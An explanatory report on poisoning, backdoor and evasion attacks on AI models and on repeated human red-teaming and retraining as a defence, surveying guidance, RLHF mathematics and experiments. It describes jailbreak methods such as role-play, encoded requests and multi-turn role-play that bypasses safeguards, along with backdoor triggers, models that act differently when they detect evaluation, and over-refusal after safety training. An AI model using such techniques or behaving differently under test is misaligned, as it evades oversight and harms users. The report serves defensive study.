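# Regular Human Red-Teaming and Retraining as a Defence Against Poisoning and Evasion of Deployed AI Models

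## What are poisoning and evasion, and what does it mean to test and retrain against them?

Poisoning and evasion are two of the oldest subjects in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against those attacks. Poisoning means tampering with the data or feedback that a model learns from, while evasion means crafting an input that makes the model fail without changing the model itself. Both become practical problems once a company deploys a model, because strangers can then send it inputs, some of which may later be used as training data. In one proposed defence, people regularly test the deployed model by attacking it and judge which attacks worked, and the company then retrains the model on what they found.

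Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define terms for these attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They classify attacks by several criteria, and the two that matter most here are the stage at which the attacker acts and what the attacker controls.

### Attacks during use and attacks during training

A mail provider, for example, trains a spam filter on messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate. The filter scores each new message, and any that score above a threshold go to the junk folder.

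In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a model, not the model itself. For example, a spammer whose "free prize" message keeps landing in junk might rewrite the same scam as a notice about an undelivered parcel, so that its score drops below the filter's threshold. Researchers demonstrated attacks of this kind on simple spam filters in 2004. Later attacks were far more mathematical, and an attacker who can only send queries and read the answers can often fool an image classifier in fewer than a thousand tries. Real attackers seem to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 evasive samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

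NIST's taxonomy uses "evasion" only for attacks on models that classify or predict, and lists attacks on chatbots separately. It makes sense to count the language-model attacks as evasion too, because they also give hostile input to a finished model. A jailbreak is a prompt that lets a user get around the restrictions on a model's output, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules, or by encoding a forbidden request so that it no longer resembles anything in the model's safety training. A prompt injection exploits the fact that applications join untrusted text to the developer's instructions. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in someone else's email can work as a command. The user types the hostile text in a direct injection, while in an indirect one a third party hides it in a web page or an email that the model will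 read, and the victim is often the user.

The spammer could also target the training data. Suppose the provider occasionally retrains its filter on messages that users have sorted. The spammer opens a few hundred accounts, sends them spam and marks every message "not spam". The next version of the filter learns from those labels and lets similar messages through. This is poisoning, in a simple form called label flipping. Attackers who cannot change the labels have to rely on the content of the examples alone, and they usually need more poisoned examples. Large language models are more exposed because developers scrape training text from sources that nobody fully controls. An attacker can buy a web domain that a published dataset still points to and change its content. The ratings that people give to a model's answers are also training data, and an attacker can poison them too.

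### What a poisoner may be after

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make the model bad at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, calls it indiscriminate poisoning. In an early example from 2008, attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, so that the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began filtering out real mail. This makes the filter useless, but routine monitoring usually detects the drop in accuracy.

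Targeted poisoning is meant to change how a model handles a few chosen inputs. The spammer might want one particular message to get through, or a competitor's invoices to go to junk. The filter handles everything else as before, so its average accuracy barely changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe these attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To plant one, the spammer puts an odd phrase, such as "blue heron", into a batch of training messages that are plainly spam and gets them labelled legitimate. The filter learns to treat messages containing "blue heron" as legitimate. Months later, any message with that phrase reaches the inbox, while the filter handles other messages normally. The first published backdoor attack, in 2017, used a small patch stuck onto images; later researchers used sunglasses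 and earrings to trigger backdoors in face-recognition systems. In a language model, the trigger can be a word that switches off the model's refusals altogether. Backdoors combine poisoning and evasion, because the attacker must first corrupt the training data and then control an input to supply the trigger.

### The loop: attack, judge, add, retrain, retest

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent in order to find failures. For the spam filter, a full round of red-teaming and retraining goes like this:

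1. Red-teamers write messages meant to slip past the filter.
2. A judge decides, for each one, whether it really was spam and whether the filter let it through.
3. The provider adds the successful attacks to its training data, with the correct label, "spam".
4. The provider retrains the filter on the old and new data together.
5. The red-teamers attack the new filter, with the old messages and with fresh ones, and the next round begins.

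Microsoft used this kind of loop on its Phi-3 language models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) calls it a "break-fix" cycle. The team curated safety data, trained on it, evaluated the result, passed candidate models to a red team, and used the red team's findings to build the next batch of data. The team reported that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically can. *ReSI* (2026) expresses the same idea in notation. Attacks that succeed against the current model, M_t, guide a search for a training recipe that produces M_{t+1}, which becomes the next target. The new model must resist the attacks while keeping its general abilities and its existing safety behaviour. Without that constraint, a model could resist every attack trivially, as a spam filter would by junking all mail.

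Testing and retraining fits evasion more naturally than poisoning. Once a successful evasion is correctly labelled, it can be used as a training example. With poisoning, the malicious data is already in the training set, so testers need to find out which records are bad or what the trigger is, and someone still has to use that finding to repair the model.

### Who attacks and who judges

"Human feedback" and "AI feedback" can describe either of the first two steps, and discussions of the subject often blur them.

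At the attacking step, a human red-teamer sends a prompt, reads the response and tries again. OpenAI describes GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming model, as working toward a goal in much the same way, and the company builds it directly into the training of its production models. After its automated red team uncovered a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. The company told users, as quoted by ITPro, that it trains against its best automated attacker while "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail".

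At the judging step, human feedback means that a person labels an output, rates it or picks the better of two. With AI feedback, a model does this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as anything that maps a response to success or failure. This includes a panel of experts, a language model with instructions, and a script that searches for fixed phrases.

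The two choices are independent. People can write attacks for a model to score, and a model can generate attacks for people to score. So a company can say it used "human red-teaming" without saying who decided what counted as a failure. Users of the spam filter who click "report spam" supply human judgement without doing any red-teaming.

### Three things called retraining

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of new examples. Cinà and colleagues describe a narrow form of it for classifiers, which changes only the last part of the network, where the label is assigned, and leaves the way the network represents its inputs fixed. Developers of language models often adjust more than that. In both cases, fine-tuning takes relatively little computation because it keeps most of what the model already learned, which is a drawback when some of that learning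 came from poisoned data.

Training from scratch means removing the suspect records from the data and training a new model from random weights. This eliminates whatever the old model learned from poisoned records, provided the cleaning caught them. A mail provider might manage this overnight, but for a large language model it means repeating the most expensive thing the company does.

The remaining option is to leave the model alone and update a detector, a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built one for jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They reason that retraining a leading language model is so slow and costly that its safety training often lags months behind the latest attacks, whereas a small classifier can keep up. Their detector can even retrain on self-labels, which are its own predictions treated as correct. Updating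 the detector doesn't make the language model itself any less vulnerable, so an attack that gets past the detector is as likely to succeed as before.

### The numbers that describe success

A detector can make two kinds of error. Say a spam filter receives 1,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones. It misses 20 of the spam messages, a false negative rate of 2%, and junks 100 of the legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 1%. Users complain, so the provider raises the threshold for junking a message. The same filter now junks only 10 legitimate messages (0.1%) but misses 60 spam messages (6%). Because moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, researchers compare detectors' false negative rates at a fixed false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, Piet and colleagues found that an existing detector, PromptGuard, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, while their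 own continuously retrained detector missed 0.2%.

Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high. If a chatbot receives a million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks, a 1% rate blocks 9,990 innocent prompts, about ten for every real attack. A 0.1% rate blocks 999, about one for every real attack, which is why the same researchers also report results at this stricter setting.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. If 30 of 200 red-team messages get through, the rate is 15%. It is probably the easiest of these measures to misread. Chouldechova and colleagues show that many studies count goals rather than attempts, so a harmful request counts as a success if any one of many tries works. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try has a probability of 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, of working at least once in 392 independent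 tries. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older model, Llama 2 7B, and sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. A retest that allows fewer tries than the original test will therefore show an improvement that retraining did not cause.

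The judge's mistakes distort the rate too. If the true success rate is a, and the judge recognises a share h of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failed attacks as successes, then the measured rate will on average be

h × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose h is 90%, f is 5%, and retraining cuts the true rate from 20% to 2%. The measured rate falls from 22% to 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the measured successes in the retest are the judge's errors. This share grows as retraining lowers the true rate, and a team that trains on these errors teaches its model to refuse things that were fine. h and f can also change, because retraining can alter a model's style of answering and style can affect the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, whose distinctive way of behaving safely led judges to mark it as harmful unusually often.

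### Why a falling success rate is not yet robustness

Say the provider retrains its filter on the 30 messages that got through, sends all 200 again, and sees the share that gets through drop from 15% to 2%. The filter now catches 196 of those 200 messages, but this test doesn't show how well it will catch new messages the spammer writes.

Vassilev and colleagues hold that a defence must be judged by how well it withstands unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and the field's defences have a poor record here. One pair of researchers bypassed ten published methods for detecting evasive inputs, and another team broke thirteen defences. Both used adaptive attacks, which target the weaknesses of a particular defence. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) evaluates non-adaptive and adaptive attacks separately. The impressive detector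 figures from Piet and colleagues rest on the assumption that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

New attacks test a repaired model better than a replay of the old ones. *ARES* (2026) describes an automated system for finding and repairing failures in language models, and reports that the rate at which the system found vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3% in a second round of red-teaming after the repair. The model improved against that system, but a person with different ideas might find more vulnerabilities. *ARES* also warns that trying to eliminate the last few per cent typically makes a model refuse too much. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on the company's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark a sixth as often as its best production model of four months earlier. But the company also wrote, in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted, that prompt injection is "unlikely to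 ever be fully 'solved'". Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that supports this view, which is that if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out.

Backdoors widen the gap between test results and actual security. The filter that learned to let through messages containing "blue heron" could still block every message in the red team's files, old and new, for an attack success rate of 0%, because nobody on the red team had any reason to type that phrase.

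## Who recommends regular testing and retraining, and why?

Governments recommend regular testing far more readily than retraining on the failures it reveals. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a review of 13 documents that propose ways to reduce AI risk, found testing and auditing in 12 of them, more than any other kind of measure. There is less official advice on retraining, and most of it is about keeping models accurate. It is even harder to find a source for the idea that people, rather than AI systems, should judge the failures.

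### The UK Code and the standard built on it

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives the most detailed official instructions on testing. Companies can choose whether to adopt the Code. If they do, developers must test the security of every model or system before releasing it, and system operators, the companies that deploy it, must test it again before deployment.

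The Code uses weaker wording for systems that are already running. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Operators "should" search their logs for signs of poisoning or of drift, which is change over time in the inputs or attacks a system faces. A company could apparently meet every "shall" in the Code without ever retesting a deployed model it had not changed.

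The Code also does not require anyone to retrain a model on the attacks that testers find. Developers shall provide security updates "where possible", which could include a retrained model, but they also need a plan for when no update is possible. The Code mostly treats retraining as something that needs checking. Whenever developers revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, they shall check and clean the data again. Operators should also be able to restore a version they know was good.

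The Code recommends independent security testers with relevant technical skills. For human oversight of systems in use, it recommends systems whose outputs the people responsible can easily assess. It doesn't tell a company to have people write the attacks or label the results, and independent testers could presumably run automated tools.

The government-commissioned *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by Sotiropoulos, defines "regularly" according to risk and operational needs. The term can mean continuous, daily or weekly action where the risk is high, and quarterly or annual action where it is low. A fraud detector and a small shop's chatbot, both among the guide's scenarios, could therefore be on very different schedules.

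The government wrote the Code as the basis for TS 104 223, a technical specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The guide is meant to be used with both. An ETSI specification is voluntary too, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

### Advice from the US and its allies, and from Germany

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with two other US agencies and cyber security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, sets out non-binding best practices. The agencies recommend that organisations verify and validate a model every time new data or user feedback goes into it, and protect that feedback as carefully as the original training data. For the spam filter, this would mean checking each new batch of "not spam" clicks before it could change the filter. They also recommend that anyone who revises training data,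 including the human ratings used to tune a language model, sign the change digitally.

The agencies do recommend retraining, but as a remedy for drift. They advise operators to add current data regularly so that the model keeps up with changes in the world. Operators must first work out whether a drop in performance is due to drift. As a rule of thumb, the agencies say that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attacker.

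This rule is weak against the attacks that matter most here. Targeted poisoning or a backdoor may cause no noticeable change. A patient spammer could also mislabel a few messages a week, so that the filter slowly gets worse. An operator who mistook this for drift and followed the advice on drift would retrain the filter on the spammer's labels.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) addresses organisations that use generative models, including many that did not build them. Its *Generative AI Models* (2025) aims to raise awareness among companies and public authorities, and can also serve as the basis for a risk analysis. In an earlier edition, Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) warned that some risk may remain even after an organisation has taken every countermeasure, because removing that risk would limit what the model can do.

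The BSI followed this in November 2025 with a guide to evasion attacks on language models. Paganini (2025), in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, lists its main measures as secure system prompts, filters for malicious content, a user's explicit confirmation before the system acts, adversarial testing and monitoring. Retraining is not among them. The guide is for developers and IT managers who run a pre-trained model such as OpenAI's GPT, who often can't retrain the model but can change the system around it. According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, the BSI also warned that even the top AI providers struggle to defend against these attacks.

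### NIST's open questions and the EU's law

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) come closest to making a general case for repeated testing, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). After holding three workshops with government and outside experts and reviewing 87 papers, they concluded that organisations need to keep testing and validating systems after deployment. They want the findings to feed back into safeguards and system design. But their report catalogues unsolved problems and sets no requirements. Workshop participants could not settle how often to test, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another asked what the right balance was between automated testing and human red-teaming. The report leaves both questions open, along with when a developer may stop re-evaluating a model.

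The EU's AI Act is the only law in this group. Its Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the article's requirement that technical solutions include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including data poisoning and model evasion. Providers choose the method. Article 15 doesn't call for retraining or set a timetable for retesting, though retraining on discovered attacks might be a sensible way to "resolve" an evasion problem.

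Article 15 also deals with feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after its release takes in its own earlier outputs, because biased outputs could reinforce themselves. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* goes further, with guiding questions for companies about what safeguards guarantee that nobody has tampered with the model during the feedback loop and whether the company reassesses cyber security risks after updates or retraining. These questions are suggestions for showing compliance, not part of the Act.

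None of this applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and the later one is for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

| Guidance or law | Testing | Retraining | Human involvement | Binding? |
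|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government's Code, the basis for ETSI TS 104 223 | Required before release and deployment; recommended after major updates | No requirement; security updates "where possible" | Independent testers and human oversight, both recommended | No |
| NSA and allied agencies | Whenever new data or user feedback enters the model | Yes, to correct drift | People sign the changes they make to data | No |
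| BSI's evasion guide, as summarised by Paganini | Adversarial testing | Not among the listed measures | Users confirm actions | No |
| Rao and colleagues (NIST AI 800-4) | Repeated after deployment, at no set interval | No specific recommendation | Balance with automation still an open question | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No explicit demand; measures to prevent and detect attacks | No explicit demand; measures to "resolve" attacks | None in this article | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

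### The reasons for testing again

One reason to test regularly is that tests before release cover only a small part of what a model will meet. Rao and colleagues point out that developers mostly run these tests in controlled settings, and that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a chatbot fails once in every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of catching the failure, but a service that handles a million conversations a day will have about 100 failures in that time. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. This supports monitoring real use more than repeating the same laboratory test, because the model could recognise the test again.

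Another reason to test regularly is that the model may have changed since the last test. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for periodic retesting because many systems keep learning after deployment, through retraining or from live data, and can develop new faults. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, note that even fine-tuning a model on harmless, commonly used data can weaken its safety training. They also describe giving red teams the final version of a model, because late fine-tuning can introduce weaknesses that earlier versions did not have. A company that retrains a model to fix one failure therefore has a new reason to test it, even if no attacker has done anything in the meantime.

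The most direct reason for retraining is that attackers change their methods. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) proposed adapting the phases of drug testing to AI tools used in cyber security. In the fourth phase, after release, developers would monitor the tools, recall any that no longer worked, and retrain models to deal with new attacks. The proposal included a public database of known exploits that other developers could use to harden their own models. Official guidance also describes threats as evolving, but it usually doesn't give the rate, which has to be measured.

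Poisoning may happen late or be discovered late. Long after a dataset is published, attackers can buy domains it links to. The NSA and its partners put the cost of buying enough of a dataset to poison it effectively at roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in some. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it takes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits a page just before the snapshot can get false text into the download before volunteers revert it. The agencies cite an analysis that found attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

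The main remedies for poisoned training data are checks on the data. A dataset's curator can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from each file, so that anyone who downloads a file can discard it if its code no longer matches. The UK government expects that developers will discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", so it requires them to document where they got public training data and recommends recording the web address and date of collection. If someone later reports that a site was poisoned in March, the developer can check whether the model was trained on data collected from that site in March, which monthly red-teaming would not reveal.

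In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary guidance, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) tell developers to use red teams and to track poisoning risks even where they can't yet measure them. In the 2025 version, they added a warning that removing backdoors may prove intractable, in which case finding one would not be enough to fix the model.

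These reasons make a good case for repeated testing, but neither they nor wide endorsement show that red-teaming finds most of a model's flaws. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work.

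Human red-teaming is also hard to do regularly because, according to Gipiškis and colleagues, a single exercise may take hundreds of hours from several experts. They describe a less labour-intensive arrangement in which developers run automated benchmarks often and call in a red team when the scores look worrying. This depends on benchmark scores correlating with red-team findings, and a new kind of attack might not affect the scores at all.

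### Where the preference for human feedback comes from

None of the guidance described above says that human feedback is better than AI feedback for finding or judging failures. The official documents say a good deal about human oversight, but a person who supervises a system or approves its actions is not necessarily labelling examples for its next round of training.

*What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* comes closest to the full proposal. It recommends retraining on new attacks and adopts Engstrom and Ho's 2020 suggestion that a human operator check a random sample of an automated tool's decisions. Staff in security operations centres already investigate logs and incidents by hand, so they could do this too and send corrections to the developer. The paper argues that human checks give a more workable measure of how the tool performs in practice. It compares human checking with leaving the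 tool unchecked, and doesn't consider using a second AI system as the checker.

Gipiškis and colleagues give reasons that could support preferring humans to AI for this work, but they do not state a preference. Their catalogue deliberately describes measures without recommending them. Its entry on adversarial training, which means training a model to respond correctly to attacks, says the examples can come from human experts, ordinary users or other AI systems, and does not rank these sources. Elsewhere, they warn that a language model used as a judge may favour longer answers, a particular political stance or its own writing, and that a model trained on its verdicts could learn to exploit these biases. They also label the use of AI to evaluate AI outputs "experimental", but do not apply that label to red-teaming in general.

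But the same catalogue also lists the faults of human judges. People can approve answers with errors they cannot spot, such as code with a hidden vulnerability, and the model then learns to produce more such answers. The NSA and its partners describe a similar problem with poisoned data, where subtle edits can look valid to a human reviewer but still affect what a model learns. Rao and colleagues found concern that people could not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems, and that keeping them involved would be expensive.

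The preference for human feedback therefore looks like an inference from several pieces of advice. Official bodies want people to stay responsible for AI systems, and researchers have documented biases in AI judges. A reader could easily infer that people should judge the failures used for retraining, but the guidance doesn't include that recommendation. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how human annotation should work alongside an AI judge, and Rao and colleagues recorded the question without an answer.

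## How do human testers' findings become training, and does the model improve?

A spam filter is easy to correct because every attack that gets past it needs the same label. Chatbots are harder. If a tester gets one to write a scam email, someone has to decide how bad the response was and what the model should have written instead, and there is no single right answer. Companies usually ask people to compare responses, then train the model towards the ones they prefer. In published experiments, repeated rounds of attack and retraining made models roughly two to four times harder for people to break, but people could still break all of them.

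### Recruiting, briefing and recording

Companies recruit different kinds of testers. Anthropic hired 324 US crowdworkers and paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). More than 350 people, including specialists in cyber security, election fraud and law, tested Meta's Llama 2 chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023). OpenAI looks for outside experts who can answer its open questions about a model. It concentrated on natural sciences and cyber security for GPT-4, and on misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2024).

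OpenAI also has to decide which version to give the testers. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do at its worst, but the findings may be out of date by release. Testing the finished product covers every safeguard, but by then the public is already using it.

Anthropic gave its testers loose instructions, asking them to "make the AI behave badly", suggesting some topics, and telling them to avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation. Meta's annotators had more structure, and built each attack from a risk category, such as criminal activity, and a style of attack, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. Testers with loose instructions can try unexpected attacks, but they may also overlook some kinds of harm. None of Anthropic's testers tried to get the models to produce malicious code, although the training data had included Python.

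Testers then record what happened. OpenAI asks for the prompt and response, the category of harm, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level. Anthropic's testers rated their own success from 0 to 4 and reported success in about 35% of attacks.

Other people may not agree with a tester's ratings. Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts again, and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the four raters, including the original tester, was only 0.32. Reducing the scale to a yes-or-no question raised this to 0.49, and leaving out the original tester raised it to 0.55. Meta settled disagreements by majority vote among three annotators, whose average agreement on Llama 2's answers was 0.92, though on a different statistic that isn't directly comparable. Meta's annotators also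 agreed more about models that rarely misbehaved, which suggests that agreement is weakest where there are the most failures to judge.

At OpenAI, staff also check whether an existing policy covers each finding. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. If no policy covers a finding, the company has to write one or decide what the model should do instead.

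### Writing or choosing a better answer

Meta first had annotators write both an attack prompt and a safe answer to it. After a few thousand examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta switched entirely to comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt meant to draw out an unsafe answer, read two answers from the model, chose the safer one and marked how much better it was.

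Anthropic's testers instead chose the more harmful of two answers in each turn of the conversation. This gave them two chances per turn to find a failure, and the less harmful answer became the preferred one for training.

Choosing between two answers is quicker than writing one, but the preferred answer may still be bad. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe. Both were safe in 47%, and just one was safe in the remaining 18%.

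### The mathematics of training on preferences

People can't rate every answer that a model produces during training, so companies train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives a score r(x, y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

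P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If y_c is the answer that the annotator chose and y_r the one they rejected, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. When annotators rate one answer significantly better, Meta subtracts a margin from the gap, which pushes the two scores further apart.

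The company then trains the chatbot itself to produce high-scoring answers. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If π₀ is the chatbot before this stage and π is the version in training, the aim is to find the π that maximises the average, over many prompts and answers, of

R(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

R is the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the chatbot could drift towards strange answers that score well but that people would dislike.

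Meta built R from two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. R used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In Meta's test, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The reward model is therefore an imperfect substitute for the human judgments it was trained on.

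### From one transcript to a changed model

*Llama 2* gives an example in which the prompt asks for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars. An early version of the model wrote a plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery, and the final version refused. As a preference pair, the prompt is x, the refusal is y_c and the email is y_r.

Suppose an untrained reward model gives the email 1.0, because it is fluent and does what the user asked, and gives the refusal 0.2. The predicted probability that a person prefers the refusal is σ(−0.8), or 31%, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises the refusal's score and lowers the email's. If the scores reach 1.5 and −0.5, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The pair's effect on the scores during training is proportional to one minus the probability, so it has shrunk from 0.69 to 0.12, and the reward model now learns more from pairs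 it still gets wrong.

The chatbot itself hasn't changed yet. Suppose it answers this prompt in only two ways, writing the email 90% of the time and refusing 10% of the time. The optimal solution to the objective above multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(R/β), then rescales so that the total is 1. With β at 1, refusals rise from 10% to 45%. With β at 0.5 they reach 86%, and at 0.25 they reach 99.7%. The probability of the scam email never reaches zero, because a positive number multiplied by an exponential stays positive. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* likewise argues that RLHF makes jailbreaks harder but by no means impossible.

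That calculation covers a single prompt, but the same weights produce all of the model's answers. Training on this pair will therefore also change its responses to other requests, and the formula doesn't show which ones. Ideally, the model would refuse every scam and still write ordinary emails. Meta's testers found that early versions of Llama 2 would refuse a direct request but then put forbidden content into a song or a poem. Training can also make a model refuse too much. Llama 2 sometimes refused harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". These refusals became more common as Meta added safety data, although they affected only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts.

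Some of the damage was unrelated to safety. The third RLHF version of Llama 2 was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on answers from the previous version, and fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

Another reason to collect human feedback regularly is that the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the chatbot changes and its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest chatbot before each round of tuning.

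### What happened when people attacked again

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran an early version of the full loop on an offensive-message detector trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the detector marked as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each. The researchers retrained the detector on 1,000 of the messages that fooled it, then ran two more rounds in which workers had to fool both the original detector and the latest one.

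Workers averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Their attacks also became subtler. When workers were asked to write something offensive with no detector to evade, 18% of their messages contained profanity, compared with only 1.2% in the third round of attacks. The share of messages containing the word "not" rose from about 3% to nearly 10%.

That comparison group also let Dinan and colleagues check whether attacks are better training data than ordinary offensive messages. They trained one detector on 3,000 attacks and another on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages, then tested both on attacks from all three rounds. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that were offensive. The detector trained on attacks scored 67.6 out of 100 and the other 41.8. On the original Wikipedia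 comments, however, the detector trained on attacks scored 78.0, compared with 83.3 for the detector before any retraining, because it flagged more harmless comments.

After three rounds of retraining on single messages, the researchers asked workers to continue a conversation instead, and the workers' average score against the best detector went back up to 2.89. The retraining had not fixed the detector's weakness against replies that are offensive only in context, such as "reading the menu doesnt count" to someone who has just said they love to read.

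Ganguli and colleagues compared different kinds of model instead of running repeated rounds. They collected 38,961 attacks on four types of chatbot, each in three sizes, and testers did not know which model they were attacking. Two of the types used a preference model (also called a reward model) trained on the testers' own comparisons. The first used it for RLHF. The second generated 16 answers and kept the two that scored as least harmful. Testers found the second type the hardest to break of the four, although its answers tended to be evasive.

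Larger RLHF models seemed harder to attack than smaller ones, but this result depends on scores from the same preference model used to train them. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Giving a model 14 example conversations that showed good behaviour made no discernible difference to how often testers reported success, although it had looked effective in earlier tests with fixed prompts.

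Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a two-page summary of the study, recommends that developers red-team regularly. The study itself is better evidence for using red-team data than for doing so repeatedly, because it did not retrain the models on the new attacks and test them again.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran what is probably the best-controlled of these experiments (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The researchers trained a detector to block any story continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors first wrote attacks by hand. In the next round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks, and in the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled all the examples. The researchers trained a new detector after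 each round but kept the number of training examples at 166,210, so that any improvement could not be due to having more data.

With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a successful attack on the original detector and 26 minutes on the final one. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. On ordinary stories, every version of the detector used a very cautious threshold, so it missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries but also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations.

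The remaining failures were mostly milder. In one attack on the original detector, a character exclaimed that an injured hand was "your only one", while the worst in a sample of attacks on the final detector only implied that someone's father had died.

Meta measured how many successful attack prompts each tester found per hour. For the smallest Llama 2 model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Meta also replayed old attacks on each new version. On average, 90% of them no longer worked, but the rest still did, even though Meta had trained on data from the exercises that found them.

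Microsoft's figures for its "break-fix" cycle look similar. After several rounds, the Phi-3 models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average, according to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*. The test used prompts from Microsoft's red team, whose findings had also shaped the training data, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with those kinds of prompt. The red team worked independently of the training team, and its members checked the automated scores by hand. They could still get violent and sexual content from a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, by role-playing over several turns in any of the four languages they tried.

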